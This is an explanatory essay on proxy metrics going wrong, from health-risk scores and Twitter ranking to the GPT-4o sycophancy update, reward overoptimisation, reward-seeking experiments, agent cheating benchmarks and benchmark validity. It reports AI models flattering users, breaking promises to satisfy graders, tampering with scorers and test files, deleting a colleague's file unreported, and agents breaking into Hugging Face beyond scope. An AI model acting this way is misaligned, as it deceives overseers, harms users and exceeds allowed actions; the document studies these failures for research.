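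Among adults in the high-risk tier, about 57 per cent went on to have at least one of the outcomes the models predict. The tier included 23 per cent of the adults who had such an outcome, partly because the state wanted no more than about a tenth of members in it. DHCS also compared results by race, ethnicity, language, age and sex, and found one subgroup of adults and one of children below its standard. The models still have no access to clinical records, so an undiagnosed illness can affect a score only indirectly. These results come from past data, and whether the new tiers improve health will become clear only after plans start using them.

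### Engagement in place of what users value

Social media companies use a looser proxy than the cost of a patient's treatment. They treat engagement with a post as a sign of its value to the reader. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked posts using ten predictions about each user, such as whether they would reply, retweet or linger on a post for at least two minutes. But people also stop to read, and reply to, posts that annoy them.

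Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the proxy by asking users directly. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose convenient results afterwards. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that hid the page and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions, reporting their own, and saying whether they wanted to see similar tweets. They also judged whether political tweets expressed hostility towards one side.

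A user who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking, so comparing the algorithm's list with the chronological one shows what the algorithm adds to the user's choice of whom to follow. The table gives the differences between the lists, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means more of the measured quality in the algorithm's list.

| Outcome | Difference from chronological list |
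|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the algorithm's list was angrier than about 68 per cent of the tweets in the chronological one. A difference of 0.24 would correspond to about 59 per cent. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets, and its labels led to similar conclusions. They had expected the algorithm's choices to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought a company would keep whatever brings people back. Contrary to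 this hypothesis, readers felt more of every emotion measured, including anger as well as happiness.

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. The engagement ranking succeeded by that measure, even though people wanted the political tweets it selected less than those the chronological ranking would have shown them.

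Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the same pool of about twenty tweets per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This list had less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The list also contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

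The researchers reduced this problem by breaking ties between tweets with the same preference score in favour of the less hostile one, instead of at random. Hostile content fell sharply, and readers did not see more content from their own side. This tie-break adds a second goal that users had not asked for, so someone has to decide whether that goal is worth having.

The preference list was exploratory rather than part of the registered plan, and it could only rearrange about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A service with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome. The main comparison has limits too. Participants came from a crowdwork site and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated every tweet, whereas most people scroll past many. The study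 compared whole rankings, so it cannot show which of the ten predictions accounted for the anger.

It also captures only immediate reactions. A user who feels worse about opponents after one tweet may no longer feel that way a few hours later. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other party. On the other hand, if angry posts reach more people, users may learn to write more of them. The chronological list would then contain more angry posts too, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's effect.

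### Thumbs-up ratings in place of helpful answers

A thumbs-up button comes closer to measuring what people value, because users press it deliberately. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in training an update to its model GPT-4o. The company wanted answers that were useful, correct, safe and consistent with its written principles, the Model Spec. The updated model instead flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

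OpenAI trains a model on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. It believes that the changes in the April update weakened the influence of its primary signal, which had kept flattery in check. A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)P + wT,$$

where $P$ is the score from the primary signal, $T$ is the score from thumbs ratings, and $w$ is the weight on the ratings. An honest reply scores 0.8 on $P$ and 0.5 on $T$, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply earns the higher reward as long as $w$ is below one-third. At a weight of 0.2 it wins by 0.74 to 0.66, and at 0.5 it loses by 0.65 to 0.75. Both signals are unchanged, and the ratings may be a good guide to most other replies, but training now favours flattery.

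The update's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model to get good ratings. The test was therefore a weak check on whether training on those ratings had made the model's behaviour worse. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy.

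OpenAI's staff do "vibe checks" on each new model before launch, and some expert testers reported that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users in the test liked it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing four employees, that users of this version were more likely to return daily. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that testers were more worried about tone and style, but The Decoder reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

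The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder. OpenAI did not publish a figure for how much more the updated model flattered people, so unlike in the other two cases, the size of the gap is unknown.

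OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to revise how the company uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more. Most of these changes are extra checks on the trained model. Neither post reports how a model trained on a different mixture of signals behaved.

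The cause is less certain than many retellings suggest. In its earlier post, OpenAI said without qualification that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About three days later, in the longer account, it called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each of several changes "may have played a part". Besides the ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Withdrawing the update removed all the changes together, so the recovery does not show that the ratings were responsible. To test that, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differ only in the thumbs signal and compare them. Controlled experiments on flattery and ratings elsewhere can make the explanation more plausible, but they cannot confirm it for this update.

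### How the three cases compare

In each case, the operators' evidence that the system worked came from the proxy or a closely related measure. The health tool predicted costs well, Twitter's users stayed longer, and ChatGPT's testers liked the new version. Better optimisation made these results more reassuring. People found the problems only by checking medical records, running a survey and reading ChatGPT's replies.

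The health-care study gives the strongest evidence about the cause, because its researchers trained models that differed only in their labels. The Twitter study shows the effect of the ranking as a whole, but not which part of it was responsible. OpenAI's account of its own mistake draws on knowledge that outsiders lack, but it gives readers no data to check. All three are fair examples of a proxy going wrong, though only the first two provide a measurement of the gap between proxy and goal.

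The cases also differ in when someone could have found the fault. Black patients' lower costs were in the hospital's records before anyone trained a model, so the label bias could have been found then. ChatGPT writes its own replies, and training can make a rare kind of reply common. Old thumbs ratings might have shown that people sometimes reward agreement, but hardly how far training would push a new model towards it. For such systems, checking the data before training cannot replace checking the model afterwards.

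The testers' unease is some evidence in favour of vibe checks, which many of the practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues also relied on, but it is only one case. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about every update, their doubts about this one would be little evidence of a problem.

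Whether a proxy has failed also depends on whose goal it is judged against. A cost model may suit a health plan that only wants to forecast its spending, and a company that sells advertising may be satisfied with time on the site. Users also differ in what they want. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that around 100,000 people, or 0.1 per cent of users, still used it daily. Their loyalty was to GPT-4o in general rather than to the April update, but it suggests that some people wanted part of what critics called sycophancy.

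### The case for convenient proxies

Each team had reasons for choosing its proxy. Insurers record costs for every patient in a standard form, whereas health has many dimensions and no single accepted measure. The care programmes were also partly meant to save money. Twitter had data on how users interacted with every tweet but rarely learned their opinion of it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and their ratings cost OpenAI almost nothing to collect.

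These proxies also carry information about the goals. The 3 per cent of patients whom the cost-trained model ranked highest had 10.5 per cent of all active chronic illnesses, three and a half times their share of the population. With a model trained on illness itself, the figure was 14.8 per cent, so the cost-trained model did about 70 per cent as well on this measure. A hospital whose only alternative was to pick patients at random would have been right to use the cost-trained model. Overall, Twitter's engagement ranking matched users' stated preferences slightly better than the chronological list did, and it did worse only on political tweets. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

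A convenient proxy can be right for most cases but wrong for a particular group or type of content, and an average tends to hide the error. Designers can then either replace the proxy or supplement it. Obermeyer and colleagues, with the manufacturer, kept cost in their index and added health to it. Some recommender researchers, including Milli in earlier work, use engagement only to the extent that it agrees with what people say they want.

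Both remedies need a second measurement, but it can be taken on a small sample. Milli and colleagues found the problem with political tweets by surveying 806 people, a tiny fraction of Twitter's users. OpenAI could have asked people to grade a few hundred replies from the old and new models for flattery. This would have cost little compared with training the update, and it would have given the uneasy testers data to weigh against the A/B results.

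## Controlled experiments: what models learn from ratings and graders

In an experiment, researchers can change the proxy and keep everything else the same, which OpenAI could not do when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. They can also choose the true goal themselves and measure how far training moves a model away from it.

### A learned reward with the true score on hand

Gao and colleagues had a "gold" reward model judge pairs of answers in place of human raters, and treated its scores as the true goal. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on 90,000 of these judgements, and then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to score well on the proxy. Because the gold model could grade any answer at almost no cost, they could follow the true score throughout training.

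The true score rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, so that $d$ measures how far training has moved the model. Under reinforcement learning, the true score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ governs how soon the proxy's errors cancel them. The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the score is $\beta d^*$, and at about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain is gone. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best achievable score is then 1.36, at a distance of 2.7, and by 7.4 the model is no better than when it started. If a better proxy lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves out to 4.5.

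Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while a single $\alpha$ fitted all sizes. The peak was not visible in the proxy's score, which seemed to keep growing roughly in proportion to $d$.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true score. The formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Answer length was an obvious possible cause of the decline, because a model can learn that longer answers tend to win, but correcting for length did not prevent the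 decline and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but never found a law for its effect. This gap matters in practice because comparisons are what a team pays for. A gold model is also more consistent than a crowd of human raters and probably easier for another model to imitate, so the distances at which the curve turned are a poor guide to where it would turn with human ratings.

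### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The proxy in that experiment was wrong in places. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues tested a case where the reward is correct, as it was for the robot that followed cones. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall.

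The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often missed the coin and went to the end of the level. This mistake became less likely as the researchers placed the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels.

A little variation in the coin's position during training can be enough to teach an agent to find the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. The agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level, presumably because running to the wall fails when the coin is even a short distance from it.

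Another approach lets the agent keep learning after the change. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right, then let it keep learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without telling it when it had earned a reward. The paper reports that this agent generalised correctly. The method still requires access to the changed levels, and a designer who knew which levels would matter could often have included them in the training data.

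### Flattery and the people who rate it

Unlike a game, advice about a quarrel has no undisputed goal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven leading models with human advisers. The models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

The Decoder recounts one case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins. The 49 per cent figure depends partly on the choice of human advisers, since strangers on Reddit may be blunter than friends.

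The paper's three experiments, with 2,405 participants, avoid this weakness by comparing people who received flattering replies with people who received other replies. A single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which covered 1,604 participants, people also rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again.

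Training a model on such ratings therefore rewards it for flattery, however many ratings are collected. However, Cheng and colleagues measured only what people reward and did not test what a model learns from those rewards.

### Models that follow the grader

For coding and mathematics, developers often replace human raters with an automatic grader, such as a program that runs tests. A model trained this way might learn to do the task, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work.

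*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what a model believed to test for reward-seeking. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

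The researchers did not put the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim there or recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with users because it guessed that the test's graders wanted this.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows the share of roughly 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

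| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model influenced by neither authority would show no difference, and one that followed the leadership's preference would show a negative difference. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. It became honest when it believed that honesty earned the reward, even though the same documents described a leadership that preferred the task to be finished.

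To test whether later versions are simply more easily influenced by documents, Højmark and colleagues ran 14 coding evaluations with preferences about trivial style choices, such as double quotation marks. The grader's influence tended to grow over the run, though not equally on every evaluation. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which counts against suggestibility as the only explanation.

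They also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it that others had trained to exploit faulty tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the exploiting version's by 86. Learning to cheat one grader may therefore make a model more attentive to graders in general.

Reinforcement learning on automatic graders may not always produce this growth over training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted in December 2026, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. However, this was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had much less of this training than o3.

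### When variety helps and when it may hurt

A theory from December 2026 implies that more varied training would make a model more likely to follow its grader, even though such training cured the CoinRun agent. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They propose a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that expresses the pressures on a trait as measurable quantities, and they report tests of it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, greater variety favours strategies that work in every environment, such as finding out what the grader rewards.

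As a simplified example that leaves out most of their framework, suppose a developer runs 1,000 training episodes. If all of them come from one coding environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded up to 1,000 times, and so can the general habit of looking for what the grader checks. If the episodes are split evenly across twenty environments, each local trick can be rewarded at most 50 times, while the general habit can still be rewarded up to 1,000 times.

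The coin results are consistent with this. When the coin is moved, running to the wall is no longer reliably rewarded, so training can remove that behaviour. Satisfying the grader is rewarded in every environment, because the grader assigns the reward. Højmark and colleagues likewise warn that a broader range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking. Variety might still help if each environment's grader were correct, since the model would at least practise good work, but its motive would remain untested until a grader made a mistake.

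To test the prediction directly, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on a few environments and one on many, and then apply the contrasting documents to both. Without such a comparison, the prediction is a reason to measure reward-seeking during training, but not to avoid varied environments.

### How often agents cheat

Training a model to satisfy a grader does harm when the grader can be fooled. The model may learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole without doing the job. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that computes the score. One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models share a base model. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts about 0.6 per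 cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9 per cent, according to a summary by the software company Noqta. However, V3 also went through ordinary chat training, which may account for part of the gap.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a larger comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), three things count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

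| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the interval around the 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large for chance, and Google's two entries show that models from one company can differ almost as much as models from rival companies. The models differ in size, data, training and safety work, so we cannot tell from the tracker which of these matters.

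The definition of cheating also affects the rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating when a model leaves the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. An agent that deletes a colleague's file might break no written rule, so Gray Swan might count the deletion as cheating when the institute would not. The institute's automatic monitor also misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. Cheating rates from different sources are therefore hard to compare.

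A low score may mean that GPT-6.2 Astra has little inclination to cheat, or that it is good at recognising when it is being checked. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model can still tell that an item it has never seen is a test. If Højmark and colleagues are right about reward-seeking, the models that follow graders most closely could do well on this kind of evaluation.

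### Acemoglu's case for simpler metrics and narrower tasks

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that developers have brought these problems on themselves. He thinks the models have a "distorted intelligence" rather than being too advanced. In his account, reinforcement learning trains models to maximise imperfect measures, such as user approval or the share of tasks completed. Developers also readjust the whole model for each new skill, so fitting it to one measure can worsen its behaviour elsewhere. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. One agent noted that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

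He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models limited to clearly defined fields such as legal work. He says he only suspects the spillover, because nobody can see clearly inside these models.

The experiments support much of the diagnosis. Gao and colleagues showed that optimising for an imperfect measure eventually lowers the true score. Results from the exploiting version of gpt-oss-120b suggest that a habit learned on one kind of task can spread to others. Faisal reports that Anthropic found something similar in August 2026, when models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

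Even a simple metric for a clearly defined task can be easy to game. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles, each passed by submitting a secret string of text. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating, and all but one model cheated. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's files. The average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but only 26.1 per cent when counting only honest solutions.

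Narrowing a model's abilities limits what it can do in pursuit of a wrong goal more reliably than it gives the model the right one. Acemoglu, who wants narrow models, could object that the models discussed above were general models doing a narrow job. A narrow model does have fewer ways to cheat, since a legal assistant without internet access cannot look up a hacking solution or break into another company. But the CoinRun agent was about as narrow as a system can be, and it still learned to run to the wall, even though its metric was a single number that was always right.

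His two criteria for metrics, that they be simple and "harder to game", can also conflict. Thaman found that hardening the test environment reduced cheating, which supports the second criterion, but hardening usually means adding protections and checks, which complicates measurement. For advice about a quarrel, the simplest metric is a thumbs-up, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' study gave flattery higher ratings.

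### What the proposed remedies can do

Developers can combine several reward models and favour only answers that all of them score highly. Suppose three reward models give an ordinary answer 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, and a strange one 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2. Ranking by average score would put the strange answer first, by 0.70 to 0.67, but ranking by lowest score would put the ordinary one first, by 0.6 to 0.2. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites several studies in which such combinations, or other pessimistic adjustments, reduced the harm from overoptimisation. The method catches errors that the reward models don't share, but if all three learned from people who enjoy flattery, a flattering answer would get three high scores.

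Adding a reward for a different quality could help where adding more copies of the same reward does not. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and reported improvements on tests of other kinds of good behaviour. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this with public data. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 100 training steps improved these traits in fields outside the training data and made the model more resistant to prompts that gave it a hostile persona. Results on two newer models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to the quality of their data and to less room for improvement. These findings suggest that the spillover that worries Acemoglu can also help developers.

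Rubrics replace one overall judgement with a list of specific questions. For advice about a quarrel, a rubric could ask whether the answer considers the other person's view and whether it names something the user did wrong. This would give a lower score to flattery that an overall rating rewards, and it states the definition of good advice openly, so people can dispute it. However, a model can learn to satisfy the rubric without giving better advice, for instance by adding a token sentence about the other person's view. None of the experiments above compared a rubric with an overall rating, so the case for rubrics rests on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

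Stopping early follows directly from the curve that Gao and colleagues found, but the peak is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising past it. A team would need to measure the true goal at intervals, perhaps by having people judge a few hundred answers from each saved version. Even stopping at the peak gives only the best true score that this proxy allows, 1.36 in the example with $\beta$ at 0.5, so a team that wants a higher score has to improve the proxy. Stopping o3's training earlier would have left the model less responsive to its grader, but also without whatever abilities the later training added.

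Instructions are easier to implement than any of these measures. Kouremetis told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately, and a stricter version of the instruction also listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed by cheating under the strictest wording, and in four models an instruction sometimes increased cheating. The cheating methods also changed, with fewer web searches and more probing of the test's infrastructure.

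The remaining option is to use checks that play no part in the model's training. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a test for agents that do machine-learning work. It logs when an agent changes the scoring code or opens the held-out data, and it detects tampering by comparing the reported score with one computed from a protected copy. Hidden tests of the same kind as the visible ones may add little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A language model that read the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, which the researchers confirmed by reviewing the work themselves.

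Careful reading also finds more cheating than routine logging does. Kouremetis's team audited every attempt individually and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of passes. Earlier audits that he cites found it in 0.3 per cent of logs on one well-known set of hacking puzzles and in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts in another study. The tasks and models were not all the same, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in how often the models cheated.

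Human checks on a model's advice need a different question from the one used in training, or they will share the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test. Cheng and colleagues found the harm by instead asking whether participants were willing to take responsibility and make amends. A company could ask its users a few weeks later whether they had settled the quarrel. This measure is slower and depends on much besides the advice, but a model cannot improve it just by agreeing with the user.

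## Reviews of benchmarks: whether evaluation metrics measure what they name

A benchmark should be an independent check on a model, since developers are supposed to keep its questions out of training. Companies cite benchmark scores when they announce new models. How strongly a high score on a "reasoning" test suggests that a model can reason depends on how the test's designers defined reasoning and chose to measure it.

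### What 445 benchmarks define and justify

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often researchers explain those steps. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini to screen out papers on other subjects, such as speed or energy use, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand. They kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and reported language models' results on it.

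For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the construct, the task, the metric and the authors' claims. In GSM8K, for example, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the construct | 78.2% |
| Defines it in a widely agreed way | about 41% |
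| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Using a contested definition is not a fault in itself, because people mean different things by "harmlessness" and an author has to pick one meaning. The figure for validity evidence is based on a lenient count, which includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

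The percentages are approximate. A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and the average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, this is equivalent to agreeing about 76 per cent of the time.

The reviewers recorded what authors reported and did not test whether any benchmark was valid, so Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The reviewers also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some of those that companies now cite most.

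Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the construct, keep other skills out of the measurement, choose tasks that represent the whole field, and disclose the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Finally, they should compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity.

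The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from those questions would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. GSM8K's designers wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic, and they handled a similar problem well by giving their model a calculator. But they held back no questions for later use, and models do significantly worse on a newer set of similar problems, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly valid for logical reasoning.

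### One language model as the grader of another

Exact matching cannot grade a summary or an essay. About 17 per cent of the benchmarks in the review used a language model as a judge for at least part of the scoring. The judge receives a criterion and either one answer to score or two to compare, sometimes with a reference answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* identifies four assumptions behind this practice: that a model can stand in for human judges, is a capable evaluator, can grade at large scale, and is cheap.

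Researchers usually defend the first assumption by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings. This convergent evidence is only as good as the ratings. Howcroft and colleagues examined twenty years of human evaluation in this field and found that studies defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all.

Many researchers validate model judges on SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries. Its human raters saw five summaries at once and scored the fluency of each from one to five. Later studies asked model judges to score fluency from one to three or from one to a hundred, or to pick the more fluent of two summaries. One prompt called the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. Correlating these judgments with the original ratings therefore compares answers to different questions. Correlations can also look artificially high when the human raters were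 very unsure of their labels.

Judges often apply their own idea of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and they mix criteria up. A judge that confuses fluency with relevance will give a high relevance score to a polished summary that leaves out the main point. A team can test for this by removing the key fact from some well-written summaries and checking that only the relevance score falls.

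Most research on judges has tested their reliability, by repeating the grading or slightly rewording the prompt. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass these tests.

Scale and low cost are real advantages, but they are no evidence that the grades are right. The saving does make it affordable to have people grade a random sample carefully. That comparison needs a statistic that allows for chance. Suppose a judge and a human expert each pass 90 per cent of answers. They would agree on 82 per cent even if both graded at random. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only

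$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17.$$

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. Caban selected the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field.

### Errors across the stages of an agent evaluation

Tests of agents can go wrong in more places than tests of single answers. Someone, often a language model, writes the tasks. A simulated customer or computer system then responds to the agent, and a judge or a fixed rule scores the outcome. Caban argues that the losses at these stages multiply:

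$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3,$$

where each $V$ is the share of valid signal that survives task writing, simulation and judging. If the stages lose 30, 20 and 25 per cent, the result is $0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42$. An evaluation whose weakest stage looks 70 per cent sound would then keep at most 42 per cent of the signal.

One study of ten popular agent benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven, and an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one benchmark's airline booking tasks. In another study, agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were politer than real ones and asked more questions. Tests with them underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

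Caban calls the formula a heuristic rather than a theorem, and its inequality does not hold in general. If the three figures are the shares of tasks that each stage handles soundly, their product, 42 per cent, is the share of tasks with no fault when faults occur independently. That share can be as high as 70 per cent if the faults tend to affect the same tasks, and as low as 25 per cent if they affect different tasks, so the product is not an upper limit. Caban also could not give a value for $V_3$ for any of the benchmarks he examined, mostly because they score with one fixed rule and there is no second grader to compare it with.

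His broader point still holds despite these objections. Agreement between judges does not make up for unrealistic tasks or customers in a test, so a team has to check each stage separately. Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to start.

### Passing tests and writing code that a maintainer would accept

For about eighteen months, AI companies measured progress in programming with SWE-bench Verified. The construct was the ability to do software engineering without help. The proxy was the share of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects that a model could fix, as judged by tests the model had not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it.

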